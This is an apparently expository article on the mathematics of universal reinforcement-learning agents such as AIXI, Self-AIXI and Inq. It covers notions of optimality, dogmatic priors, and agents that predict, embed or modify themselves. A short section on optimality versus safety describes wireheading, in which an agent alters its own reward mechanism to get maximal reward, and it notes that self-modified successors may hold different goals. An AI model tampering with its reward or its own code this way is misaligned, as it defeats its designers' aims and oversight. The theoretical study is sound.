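# Optimality and safety guarantees for universal agents that model or modify themselves

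## Universal agents and three kinds of self-reference

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment and learns to act in any environment a computer program could generate. The best-known one is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in the 1960s, with ordinary planning for reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as an ideal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report.

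The standard theorems about AIXI assume that the agent is outside the world it predicts and that its program never changes. But a program on a physical computer is part of the world, may predict its own actions, and may be able to edit its own code. Since the early 2000s, researchers have been studying which guarantees still hold under those conditions.

### Actions, percepts and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept from its environment. The percept consists of an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a goal-checking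 module.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. Both may depend on the entire past, and an environment may contain a trap, which is a situation where reward is permanently reduced and no action leads out. Textbook theory of learning from reward usually assumes instead that the latest observation contains everything relevant and that the agent can recover from any mistake.

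Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every history:

$$\nu^{\pi}(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, $e_k$ is the percept, and $h_{<k}$ is the history before that step. The agent's factors are separate from the environment's in this product, which will be important later.

Rewards may continue forever, so their plain sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward $k$ steps ahead count $\gamma^k$ times as much as a reward now. The value of a policy in an environment, after a history $h_{<t}$, is the expected discounted future reward:

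$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots\mid h_{<t}\right]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every pull. The right lever gives nothing for the first three pulls and 1 at every pull after that. With $\gamma=0.9$, always pulling left has value 0.5, and always pulling right has value $0.9^3=0.729$. With $\gamma=0.5$, always pulling left still has value 0.5, but always pulling right has value only 0.125. The better policy therefore depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ as well as on the machine. At $\gamma=0.9$, rewards beyond the next 44 steps have less than one percent of the total weight.

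### Mixtures, dominance and Solomonoff's prior

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. An agent that does not know it can keep a list of hypotheses, give each a positive weight $w_\nu$, and use the weighted average, the mixture $\xi$, as its belief:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_{\nu}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The double bar means "the probability of these percepts if the agent takes these actions". After each percept, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the hypotheses that gave that percept a higher probability.

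In the lever example with $\gamma=0.9$, the agent might not know whether the right lever works as described or never gives a reward. It could pull right four times and go back to the left lever if the fourth pull gives no reward. This trial has value 0.729 if the right lever works and $0.9^4\times0.5\approx0.328$ if it doesn't. Since the left lever has a sure value of 0.5, the trial is worth making once the agent's weight on the right lever working exceeds about 0.43. This calculation needs no separate rule for exploration. As Genewein and colleagues observe of AIXI, the agent explores when it expects the information to increase its reward, and stops when it is sure enough.

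Many proofs depend on the fact that a mixture dominates each of its hypotheses. All the terms in the sum are non-negative, so $\xi$ gives any history, however long, at least $w_\nu$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. A hypothesis with a starting weight of one in a million may look bad for a long time, but the mixture's probability for any history never falls below a millionth of that hypothesis's own. For learning, the important case is the process that actually generates the history. If that process has positive weight, a condition known as a grain of truth, the mixture dominates it.

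Solomonoff's prior settles which hypotheses to include and how to weight them. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the shortest stretches of input $p$ that make the machine print $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is their length in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a 20-bit program slightly less than a millionth. A string of a million zeros has a short program and so a comparatively high probability, while a typical sequence of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than the sequence itself. Up to a constant factor, $M$ equals a mixture that gives each hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length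 of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. The prior therefore favors simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends, but still gives complicated ones a little weight. Replacing $U$ with another universal machine changes $M$ by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large.

### Missing probability and degrees of computability

Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more. Because of these programs, the probabilities that $M$ gives to the possible next symbols can sum to less than 1. For example, a zero might have probability 0.5 and a one 0.3, with 0.2 missing. A function that allows such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. Formally, a semimeasure $\nu$ satisfies $\nu(x)\ge\sum_a\nu(xa)$ for every string $x$, where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols, and gives the empty string probability at most 1. When equality holds in both conditions,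 $\nu$ is a probability measure.

The missing 0.2 can be interpreted in more than one way. It is commonly read as a "chance of death", at which the interaction ends, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this with a reading on which the agent is ignorant of what follows. The standard value function assigns the missing part no further reward, which is the worst possible outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Wyeth and Hutter recover that function as a special case of the ignorance reading, so using the standard formulas does not require interpreting the missing part as a chance of death.

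Silent programs also explain why the theory needs several grades of computability. A function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any requested precision and then halt. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to the value, though the program need not bound the error of any estimate. $M$ is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ prints $x$. The remaining error is unknown because a program that has been silent for a billion steps may still print $x$.

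A function is limit-computable if a program's estimates of it converge, even if they move both up and down before settling. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm. It can be stopped at any time, and its answer will be close if it has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. The probability of the next symbol under Solomonoff's prior, $M(xa)/M(x)$, is of this type, because the estimates of $M(xa)$ and $M(x)$ both rise and their ratio can therefore go up or down. Above this level, an ordinary program cannot even approximate the answer without an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts.

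### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI's hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable environments, with simpler ones weighted more, and its policy is the best plan under their mixture. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the rule for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. In the notation used here, AIXI's action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

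The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program $q$ that would turn the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_m$ into the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_m$. Because the sequence includes the steps already taken, any program that contradicts the past is excluded. This sum measures how plausible one complete course of events is, and the bracket before it holds the reward still to come in that course. AIXI then works backwards from its final step. It averages over the last percept, picks the best last action, averages over the percept before that, and so on until it reaches the present, where it takes the action with the highest score. The calculation is the same as in the lever example, but with every program in place of the two hypotheses.

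With discounting, the agent can live forever. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the rule as $\arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a)$, where $Q^*_\xi(h,a)$ is the value, under the mixture, of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards.

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its model class. The mixture $\xi$ is lower semicomputable, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, with its original definition of value over an infinite future, is not even limit-computable. They trace this to exact ties in value between actions, which are hard to detect, and to the original definition's conditioning on the agent surviving forever. An agent that uses a step-by-step definition of value and accepts actions within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit-computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that even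 this agent is not lower semicomputable, so it too falls outside its own model class.

### Predicting oneself, being in the world, rewriting oneself

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes but have "mutually inaccessible work tapes". Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. Researchers usually call such an agent dualistic. Self-reference can enter this two-machine model in three ways, each of which conflicts with a different part of it.

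An agent may have to predict its own actions, just as someone deciding whether to buy a year's gym membership has to guess how often they will go. AIXI makes no such predictions. Its formula sums over future percepts and maximises over future actions, so it has beliefs about what it will see but none about what it will do. This assumes that the planner controls its future actions. Self-AIXI, a variant that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops this assumption. It keeps a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies it might be running, uses $\zeta$ to predict its later actions, and optimises only the present one. Wyeth and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, liken this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

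An agent may also be part of the world it predicts. For example, a trading program's own orders may move the prices it forecasts, and copies of it may trade in the same market. Two of AIXI's assumptions then fail. The first is that the agent's factors and the environment's factors in the probability of a history describe separate things, which fails because the same code or hardware may determine both. The second is that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, which are all lower semicomputable. This fails if the agent is AIXI, because a world that contains AIXI is not lower semicomputable.

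*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents inside their world embedded. These agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Meulemans and colleagues model this situation by replacing the separate policy and environment with a single "universe", one probability distribution over both actions and percepts, so the agent's own action can be evidence about the rest of the world. Self-AIXI instead keeps its beliefs about itself and its beliefs about the environment in separate mixtures, which makes it a dualistic agent with a self-model.

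Finally, an agent may be able to rewrite its own program. A robot might replace its running controller with a new one that chooses every later action. AIXI's formalism cannot represent this change because it assumes that one policy governs the agent's whole lifetime, so actions can influence percepts but not the policy itself. Without that assumption, the agent needs grounds for handing control to a successor, the program that acts after the change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

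These complications can occur separately. A program can overwrite itself without having beliefs about its own behaviour, and Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour without being part of its environment. In a physical machine they tend to occur together, because both the agent and its surroundings can alter the parts it is made of. Orseau and Ring took this to the extreme in 2012 with a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

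### Optimal is not the same as safe

Optimality concerns value, or how close a policy comes to the best reward obtainable. Safety concerns what the agent does to get there, including whether it causes irreversible damage and whether it keeps pursuing what its designers wanted. Leike describes the clearest case of an agent that is optimal but unsafe. A learning algorithm that acts in the real world could in principle change its own hardware and software, and the most efficient way to collect reward would then be to alter the reward mechanism so that it always gives the maximum. Researchers call this wireheading. A robot that manages it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, so its value is 1, and no policy can score higher. The designers would call the project a failure, but the formalism doesn't capture this failure because it takes the reward as given and doesn't specify where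 it comes from.

The two standards can also conflict while the agent is still learning. An agent that must eventually match the best policy in every environment has reason to try actions whose effects it does not know, and a cautious designer might forbid some of them. Leike notes that current algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot use what it learned. Self-modification adds another difficulty, because a successor can earn more reward than the original program and still have different goals.

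## What it means for a universal agent to be optimal

The optimal value $V^*_\mu$ is the highest value any policy can reach in the environment $\mu$. A universal agent does not know $\mu$ at the start, so a definition of optimality must specify which environments count, how much each one counts, and whether early mistakes matter. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and the same agent can be optimal under one and not under another, even in very simple cases.

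### Two doors

Suppose an agent's first action is to go through a left or a right door. In environment L, the left door leads to reward 1 at every later step, and the right door leads to reward 0 at every later step. In the mirror environment R, the doors are swapped. No later action changes the rewards, so the wrong door is a trap.

A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has value $p$ in L and $1-p$ in R. These values add up to 1, so no policy can have the optimal value of 1 in both environments. For example, always going left gives 1 in L and 0 in R, and tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 in each.

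### Optimality from the first step

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest possible value under the agent's mixture $\xi$. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction. At the start, a policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. If the agent gives L weight 0.7 and R weight 0.3, going left is worth 0.7, going right 0.3 and tossing a coin 0.5, so going left is Bayes-optimal. If the true environment is R, the agent will never receive reward, but its choice was still Bayes-optimal because the definition depends only on the agent's beliefs.

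Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the same average as a measure of intelligence in 2007, with a universal mixture supplying the weights:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi$$

AIXI gets the maximum score if it uses the same mixture as the measure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, apply the measure to the two doors, giving L a weight of 0.999 and spreading the remaining 0.001 over all other environments. Every policy that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every one that starts by going right scores below 0.001. Giving the 0.999 to R instead would reverse the ranking.

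Pareto optimality compares policies without weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) proved that every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted average would be higher, which contradicts Bayes-optimality. He also proved a "balanced" version, in which any other policy's weighted gains are no larger than its weighted losses. This amounts to having the maximum Legg-Hutter score.

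With the two doors, every policy is Pareto optimal, because whatever it gains in L it loses in R. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment, there is a history after which the two first choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever for $\pi$'s choice and 0 forever for any other. $\pi$ does better in that environment, so the rival does not beat $\pi$ everywhere. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from a policy that always takes the same action.

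### Optimality in the long run

The other definitions allow the agent time to learn. Most of them concern the gap between the best value still available and the value of the agent's policy, along the history that the agent itself produces:

$$\Delta_t=V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced a strong and a weak requirement on this gap. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a third, based on the gap's expected size. Each requirement must hold in every environment of the class.

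| Asymptotic optimality | Requirement | Mistakes it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t\to0$ with probability 1 | Mistakes whose cost shrinks to zero |
| Weak | $\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t\to0$ with probability 1 | Endless costly mistakes, in a shrinking share of time steps |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t]\to0$ | Endless costly mistakes, with a probability that shrinks to zero |

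Each requirement has an $\varepsilon$ version, in which the quantity must eventually stay below every level above $\varepsilon$ but need not go to zero. For the strong requirement, this means $\limsup_{t\to\infty}\Delta_t\le\varepsilon$ with probability 1.

Every policy meets all these requirements in the two-door example. Once an agent goes right in L, every policy available to it has a value of 0, so the gap is 0. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it led itself into such a "hell". They think this is probably unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

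An example from Leike and colleagues shows how the strong requirement differs from the weak one. One lever always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It pulls the bad lever only 20 times in the first million steps, so the average gap goes to zero. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at each of those pulls, however late it comes. The policy is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal, but not strongly or in mean.

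A policy is self-optimizing if its gap goes to zero on histories generated by a given policy, possibly a different one. Lattimore and Hutter use a stricter definition that covers all histories. Kim and Lee show that a strongly $\varepsilon$-optimal policy may not be even approximately self-optimizing. Their agent AIQI predicts its future reward directly from past experience, without a model of the environment. On a history generated by another policy, it learns which actions led to high reward when that policy chose the later actions. Those may be the wrong actions for an agent that could choose better ones afterwards.

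Hutter's older version of self-optimization compares average reward over a whole lifetime, as lifetimes get longer. The wrong door does matter under this version, because the average stays at 0 when it could have been 1, so no policy is self-optimizing in this sense for both L and R.

Regret also counts what the agent has already lost. It is the difference between the best expected total reward over $m$ steps and the agent's own, without discounting:

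$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big]$$

Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$ goes to zero. In the two-door example, a coin-tossing policy has a regret of 500,000 in each environment after a million steps, and every policy has at least that much in one of them. So no policy can have sublinear regret in both environments.

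To rule out such cases, Leike and colleagues assume recoverability, which means that an agent that switches to the optimal policy after following any other must, in the long run, expect nearly the same value as if it had acted optimally throughout. They prove that, with this assumption and a well-behaved discount function, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret. The assumption is very demanding with a fixed discount factor, because the agent's horizon stays the same and recovery has to become ever quicker. The converse is false. For example, the agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of 20 after a million steps, but the gap between its value and the optimal value does not go to zero in mean.

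### When Bayes-optimal agents become optimal

Hutter's self-optimizing theorem is the main positive result for AIXI-like agents. If any policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ with a self-optimizing rival $\tilde\pi$:

$$w_\mu\,(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu-V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu)$$

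The first step holds because no shortfall is negative, and the second because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value. If the rival's shortfalls all go to zero, so does the right-hand side, and dividing by $w_\mu$ gives the result. For example, if the true environment has weight 0.01 and the rival is within 0.0001 of the optimum in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy is within 0.01 of the optimum in the true environment. With discounted future value, the weights change as evidence comes in, but Hutter shows that the weight of the true environment almost surely does not fall to zero.

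The rival must succeed on the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent produces, and these may contain too little information. In the previous section's machine, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and the right lever may or may not work. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the right lever is worthwhile only if the agent gives a weight above about 0.43 to the possibility that it works. An agent that starts with a weight of 0.3 pulls left, learns nothing about the right lever, and so pulls left forever. If the right lever works, the agent's value stays 0.229 below the optimum.

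No other agent would do better in both cases after such a history, because testing the lever loses 0.172 if it is broken and leaving it alone loses 0.229 if it works. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) note in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that Bayesian agents can fail even in a finite class of deterministic environments with positive weight on each. Their agent succeeds in every finite class by acting on the most favorable hypothesis that its experience has not ruled out. Here it would assume that the right lever works and test it.

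A more patient agent also needs less weight on a working lever to justify the test. With a discount factor of 0.99, any weight above about 0.04 is enough. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, any positive weight is eventually enough. Hutter used a growing horizon to prove that Bayes-optimal agents are self-optimizing in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy visits every state again and again. The horizon grows if step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, for example, but not with the usual fixed discount factor.

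For undiscounted average reward, Hutter also describes a simple self-optimizing policy. In a lifetime of $m$ steps, it acts randomly for about $m^{2/3}$ steps to estimate the environment, then follows the best policy for its estimate. With a million steps, it explores for about 10,000, or one percent of its life, and its estimation error is also on the order of one percent. But Leike and Hutter note that no self-optimizing policy exists for the class of all computable environments, so Hutter's theorem does not apply to that class.

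### Why AIXI falls short

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Orseau (2010) disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. According to Lattimore and Hutter's summary, the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. The result extends to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

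Lattimore and Hutter then proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. A policy is deterministic if the history determines each action.

The proof starts from an environment where the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", meaning runs that cover more than a quarter of the discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, three steps are enough. Now take a second environment that is identical until the policy has made its last long run. After that, once a long run of "down" is completed, every further "down" gives a reward of 1. The policy never makes another long run, so its history is the same in both environments and its value stays at or below 0.5. Always playing "down" has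 a value of at least 0.75, which is at least 1/4 higher.

Kim and Lee cite this theorem for the broader claim that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. The published proof establishes 1/4 only for policies that stop making long runs. A policy that keeps making them loses at least 1/8 at the start of each run in the first environment, so the proof as written excludes only $\varepsilon$ below 1/8. If a long run is instead defined by a third of the discount weight, the loss is at least 1/6 for both kinds of policy. With either definition, every deterministic policy falls short of optimal by a fixed amount, again and again, in some computable environment.

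No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, one can program an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes. Lattimore and Hutter show that incomputable deterministic policies also fail to be weakly asymptotically optimal if the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age.

### Agents that keep exploring

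With a fixed discount factor, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for deterministic computable environments. It acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that fits its history, but at each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts acting randomly for about $\log t$ steps. These bursts, about 14 in the first million steps, are frequent enough to expose any important error in the agent's model but too rare to affect its average value. For stochastic environments, Lattimore's later agent BayesExp adds phases of deliberate information-gathering to a Bayes-optimal agent. It is also weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

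An agent using Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, explores by picking one environment at random according to its current weights, following the optimal policy for that environment until most of the discount weight has passed, and then picking again. Leike and colleagues proved that this method is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The proof relies on the agent's predictions about its own future history becoming accurate.

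They also showed that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In their example, the safe action gives a reward of 0.5, but the agent also considers infinitely many environments in which a two-step detour becomes better after some time. Experience never rules out the later times, so the agent tries the detour infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value halfway through each attempt is at least 0.045 below the optimum.

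Exploration of this kind can lose a lot of reward by the agent's own estimate. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two-door environments, Thompson sampling goes left with probability 0.7. Its value under the mixture is $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, compared with 0.7 for the Bayes-optimal choice. Leike and colleagues describe a more extreme example with 1,001 levers. The first lever gives a reward of 0.999, one unknown lever gives 1 and the others give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stays with the first lever, and over 1,000 steps it gets 1 less in total reward than it would from the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and so loses about 500.

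Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, were the first to show that strong asymptotic optimality is possible in all computable stochastic environments. Their agent Inq normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, but sometimes follows an "expedition", a plan of $m$ steps chosen to teach it as much as possible about its environment. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

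$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\}$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information the agent expects to gain from the expedition, measured by how far its beliefs would shift, and $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities of all expeditions from adding up to more than 1. Inq decides again at each step whether to continue, so a ten-step expedition requires ten separate random choices. If it committed to long expeditions in advance, its value would drop sharply each time it began one.

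The proof relies on Inq's prior leaving only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Since Inq explores whenever it expects to learn something, this can happen only if it has almost nothing left to learn from any plan of a given length, including plans it would not otherwise choose. Its predictions then become accurate for all such plans, so the plan it judges best is close to the best one. The theorem requires a bounded horizon, which means that the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted. A fixed discount factor satisfies this requirement.

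Inq escapes the 2011 impossibility result because its policy is random. Value is an average over the agent's future random choices, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a run that loses reward lowers it by at most a thousandth, whereas the value of a deterministic policy about to start the same run falls by the full loss. A random policy can also explore infinitely often while its probability of exploring goes to zero, for example with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality notions lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but cites only the theorem for deterministic policies.

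A strongly asymptotically optimal agent also eventually becomes close to Bayes-optimal. Kim and Lee proved that if a policy is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in every environment of a class, its value under any mixture of that class is eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the best value under that mixture.

### Dogmatic priors

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little in the long run for predicting a computable sequence, because a different machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. But an agent's actions determine which data it sees, so a bad prior can prevent the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

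Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with a "dogmatic prior". Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure from it. Then define a new mixture:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, since every environment in AIXI's class keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability, so the weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99 percent sure that departing from $\pi$ would bring reward 0 forever, so it values a departure at no more than 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

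The damage can be large even in easy tasks. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior earns an average of a third, whereas random guessing would earn a half. Leike and Hutter also prove that some priors bring AIXI's intelligence score, measured with the original mixture, arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores almost the highest possible under some mixture. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

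Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to dismiss these priors on the grounds that the machines behind them are unnatural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. But choosing the reference machine raises the same problem, and the requirement may not exclude much. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs 7 extra bits to simulate the original one. The length of the program that simulates the dogmatic machine on the original one depends mainly on how complicated the original machine and $\pi$ are, and the policy "do nothing" is very simple.

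The construction also has limits. AIXI will abandon $\pi$ if the reward it expects from following $\pi$ falls low enough, and Hutter's result for ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon holds for every prior with positive weights. Leike and Hutter also note that an agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction, because the threat of losing all later reward cannot deter it.

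A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* objects to forced exploration as a remedy, arguing that an agent with a good prior already explores as much as it should, and that a fixed period of forced exploration may not rule out the hypotheses that cause disaster later if the prior is bad. The second point is sound for any learning period that ends. It applies less to Inq, which keeps a chance of exploring as long as it has something to learn, and whose guarantee holds for any prior that gives the true environment positive weight and has finite entropy. But that guarantee doesn't limit how long Inq may take to overcome a bad prior. And if departing from $\pi$ does lead to reward 0 forever, Inq may learn this by departing from it, and would still count as strongly asymptotically optimal.

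## Why the usual convergence proof fails for an agent that must predict itself

A Bayesian agent that is separate from its environment learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, and so learns the policy's value. The proof requires the agent to give positive weight to the process that generates its history. That process is the environment if the agent predicts only percepts, but it includes the agent itself if the agent also predicts its own actions. A large class of hypotheses usually does not contain the agent that reasons about it, so the requirement usually fails in the second case.

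### The proof for an agent outside its environment

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $w$ its starting weight in the mixture $\xi$, and $\pi$ the agent's policy. The proof begins with a grain of truth, $w>0$. The mixture then dominates $\mu$, so every history $h$ satisfies

$$\xi^{\pi}(h)\ge w\,\mu^{\pi}(h)$$

Each side of the inequality is a product of the agent's factors and the environment's factors. The agent's factors are the same on both sides and cancel, so the inequality only concerns percepts. It therefore holds for every policy, so the proof covers AIXI even though AIXI is incomputable.

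Dominance limits the agent's total prediction error. Suppose each percept is a single bit, the environment is deterministic, and $w=1/1024$. The agent always predicts the bit that $\xi$ considers more likely. Whenever it is wrong, $\xi$ gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability $\xi$ assigns to the percepts so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1, and dominance keeps it from falling below 1/1024, so the agent makes at most 10 mistakes. For a general weight, the limit is $\log_2(1/w)$.

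In a random environment, even a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes mistakes. The proof then uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the believed one:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu^{\pi}(h_{1:n})}{\xi^{\pi}(h_{1:n})}\right]\le\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The bound holds because dominance keeps the ratio at or below $1/w$. The divergence over $n$ steps is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so with $w=1/1024$ these add up to at most $\ln 1024\approx6.9$, however many steps the agent takes. Leike derives a bound on mistakes from this. For example, if one of the two possible bits always has a probability of at least 0.9, the agent can expect at most about 17 more mistakes than a predictor that knows $\mu$. The bound does not limit how late those mistakes may come.

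The next step is a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. It requires absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under the agent's belief also has probability zero in reality. Dominance guarantees this. Under this condition, the belief merges with the truth, meaning that with probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$ assign to any future event shrinks to zero as the history grows. This includes events that no finite amount of data can settle. Leike's example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If it is true, a belief that dominates the truth assigns it a probability approaching 1, even though the agent has seen only finitely many ravens.

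The ratio $\xi^\pi(h)/\mu^\pi(h)$ helps to explain why. If no probability is missing from $\xi$, the expected next value of this ratio in the true environment equals its current value. Since the ratio also cannot be negative, it almost surely converges to a limit, and dominance keeps this limit at or above $w$. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, $\xi$ and $\mu$ must assign nearly the same probability to each new percept that arrives.

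Finally, close beliefs give close values. Value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two distributions differ by at most 0.01 on every event, the values they give a policy also differ by at most 0.01. Hence

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to0$$

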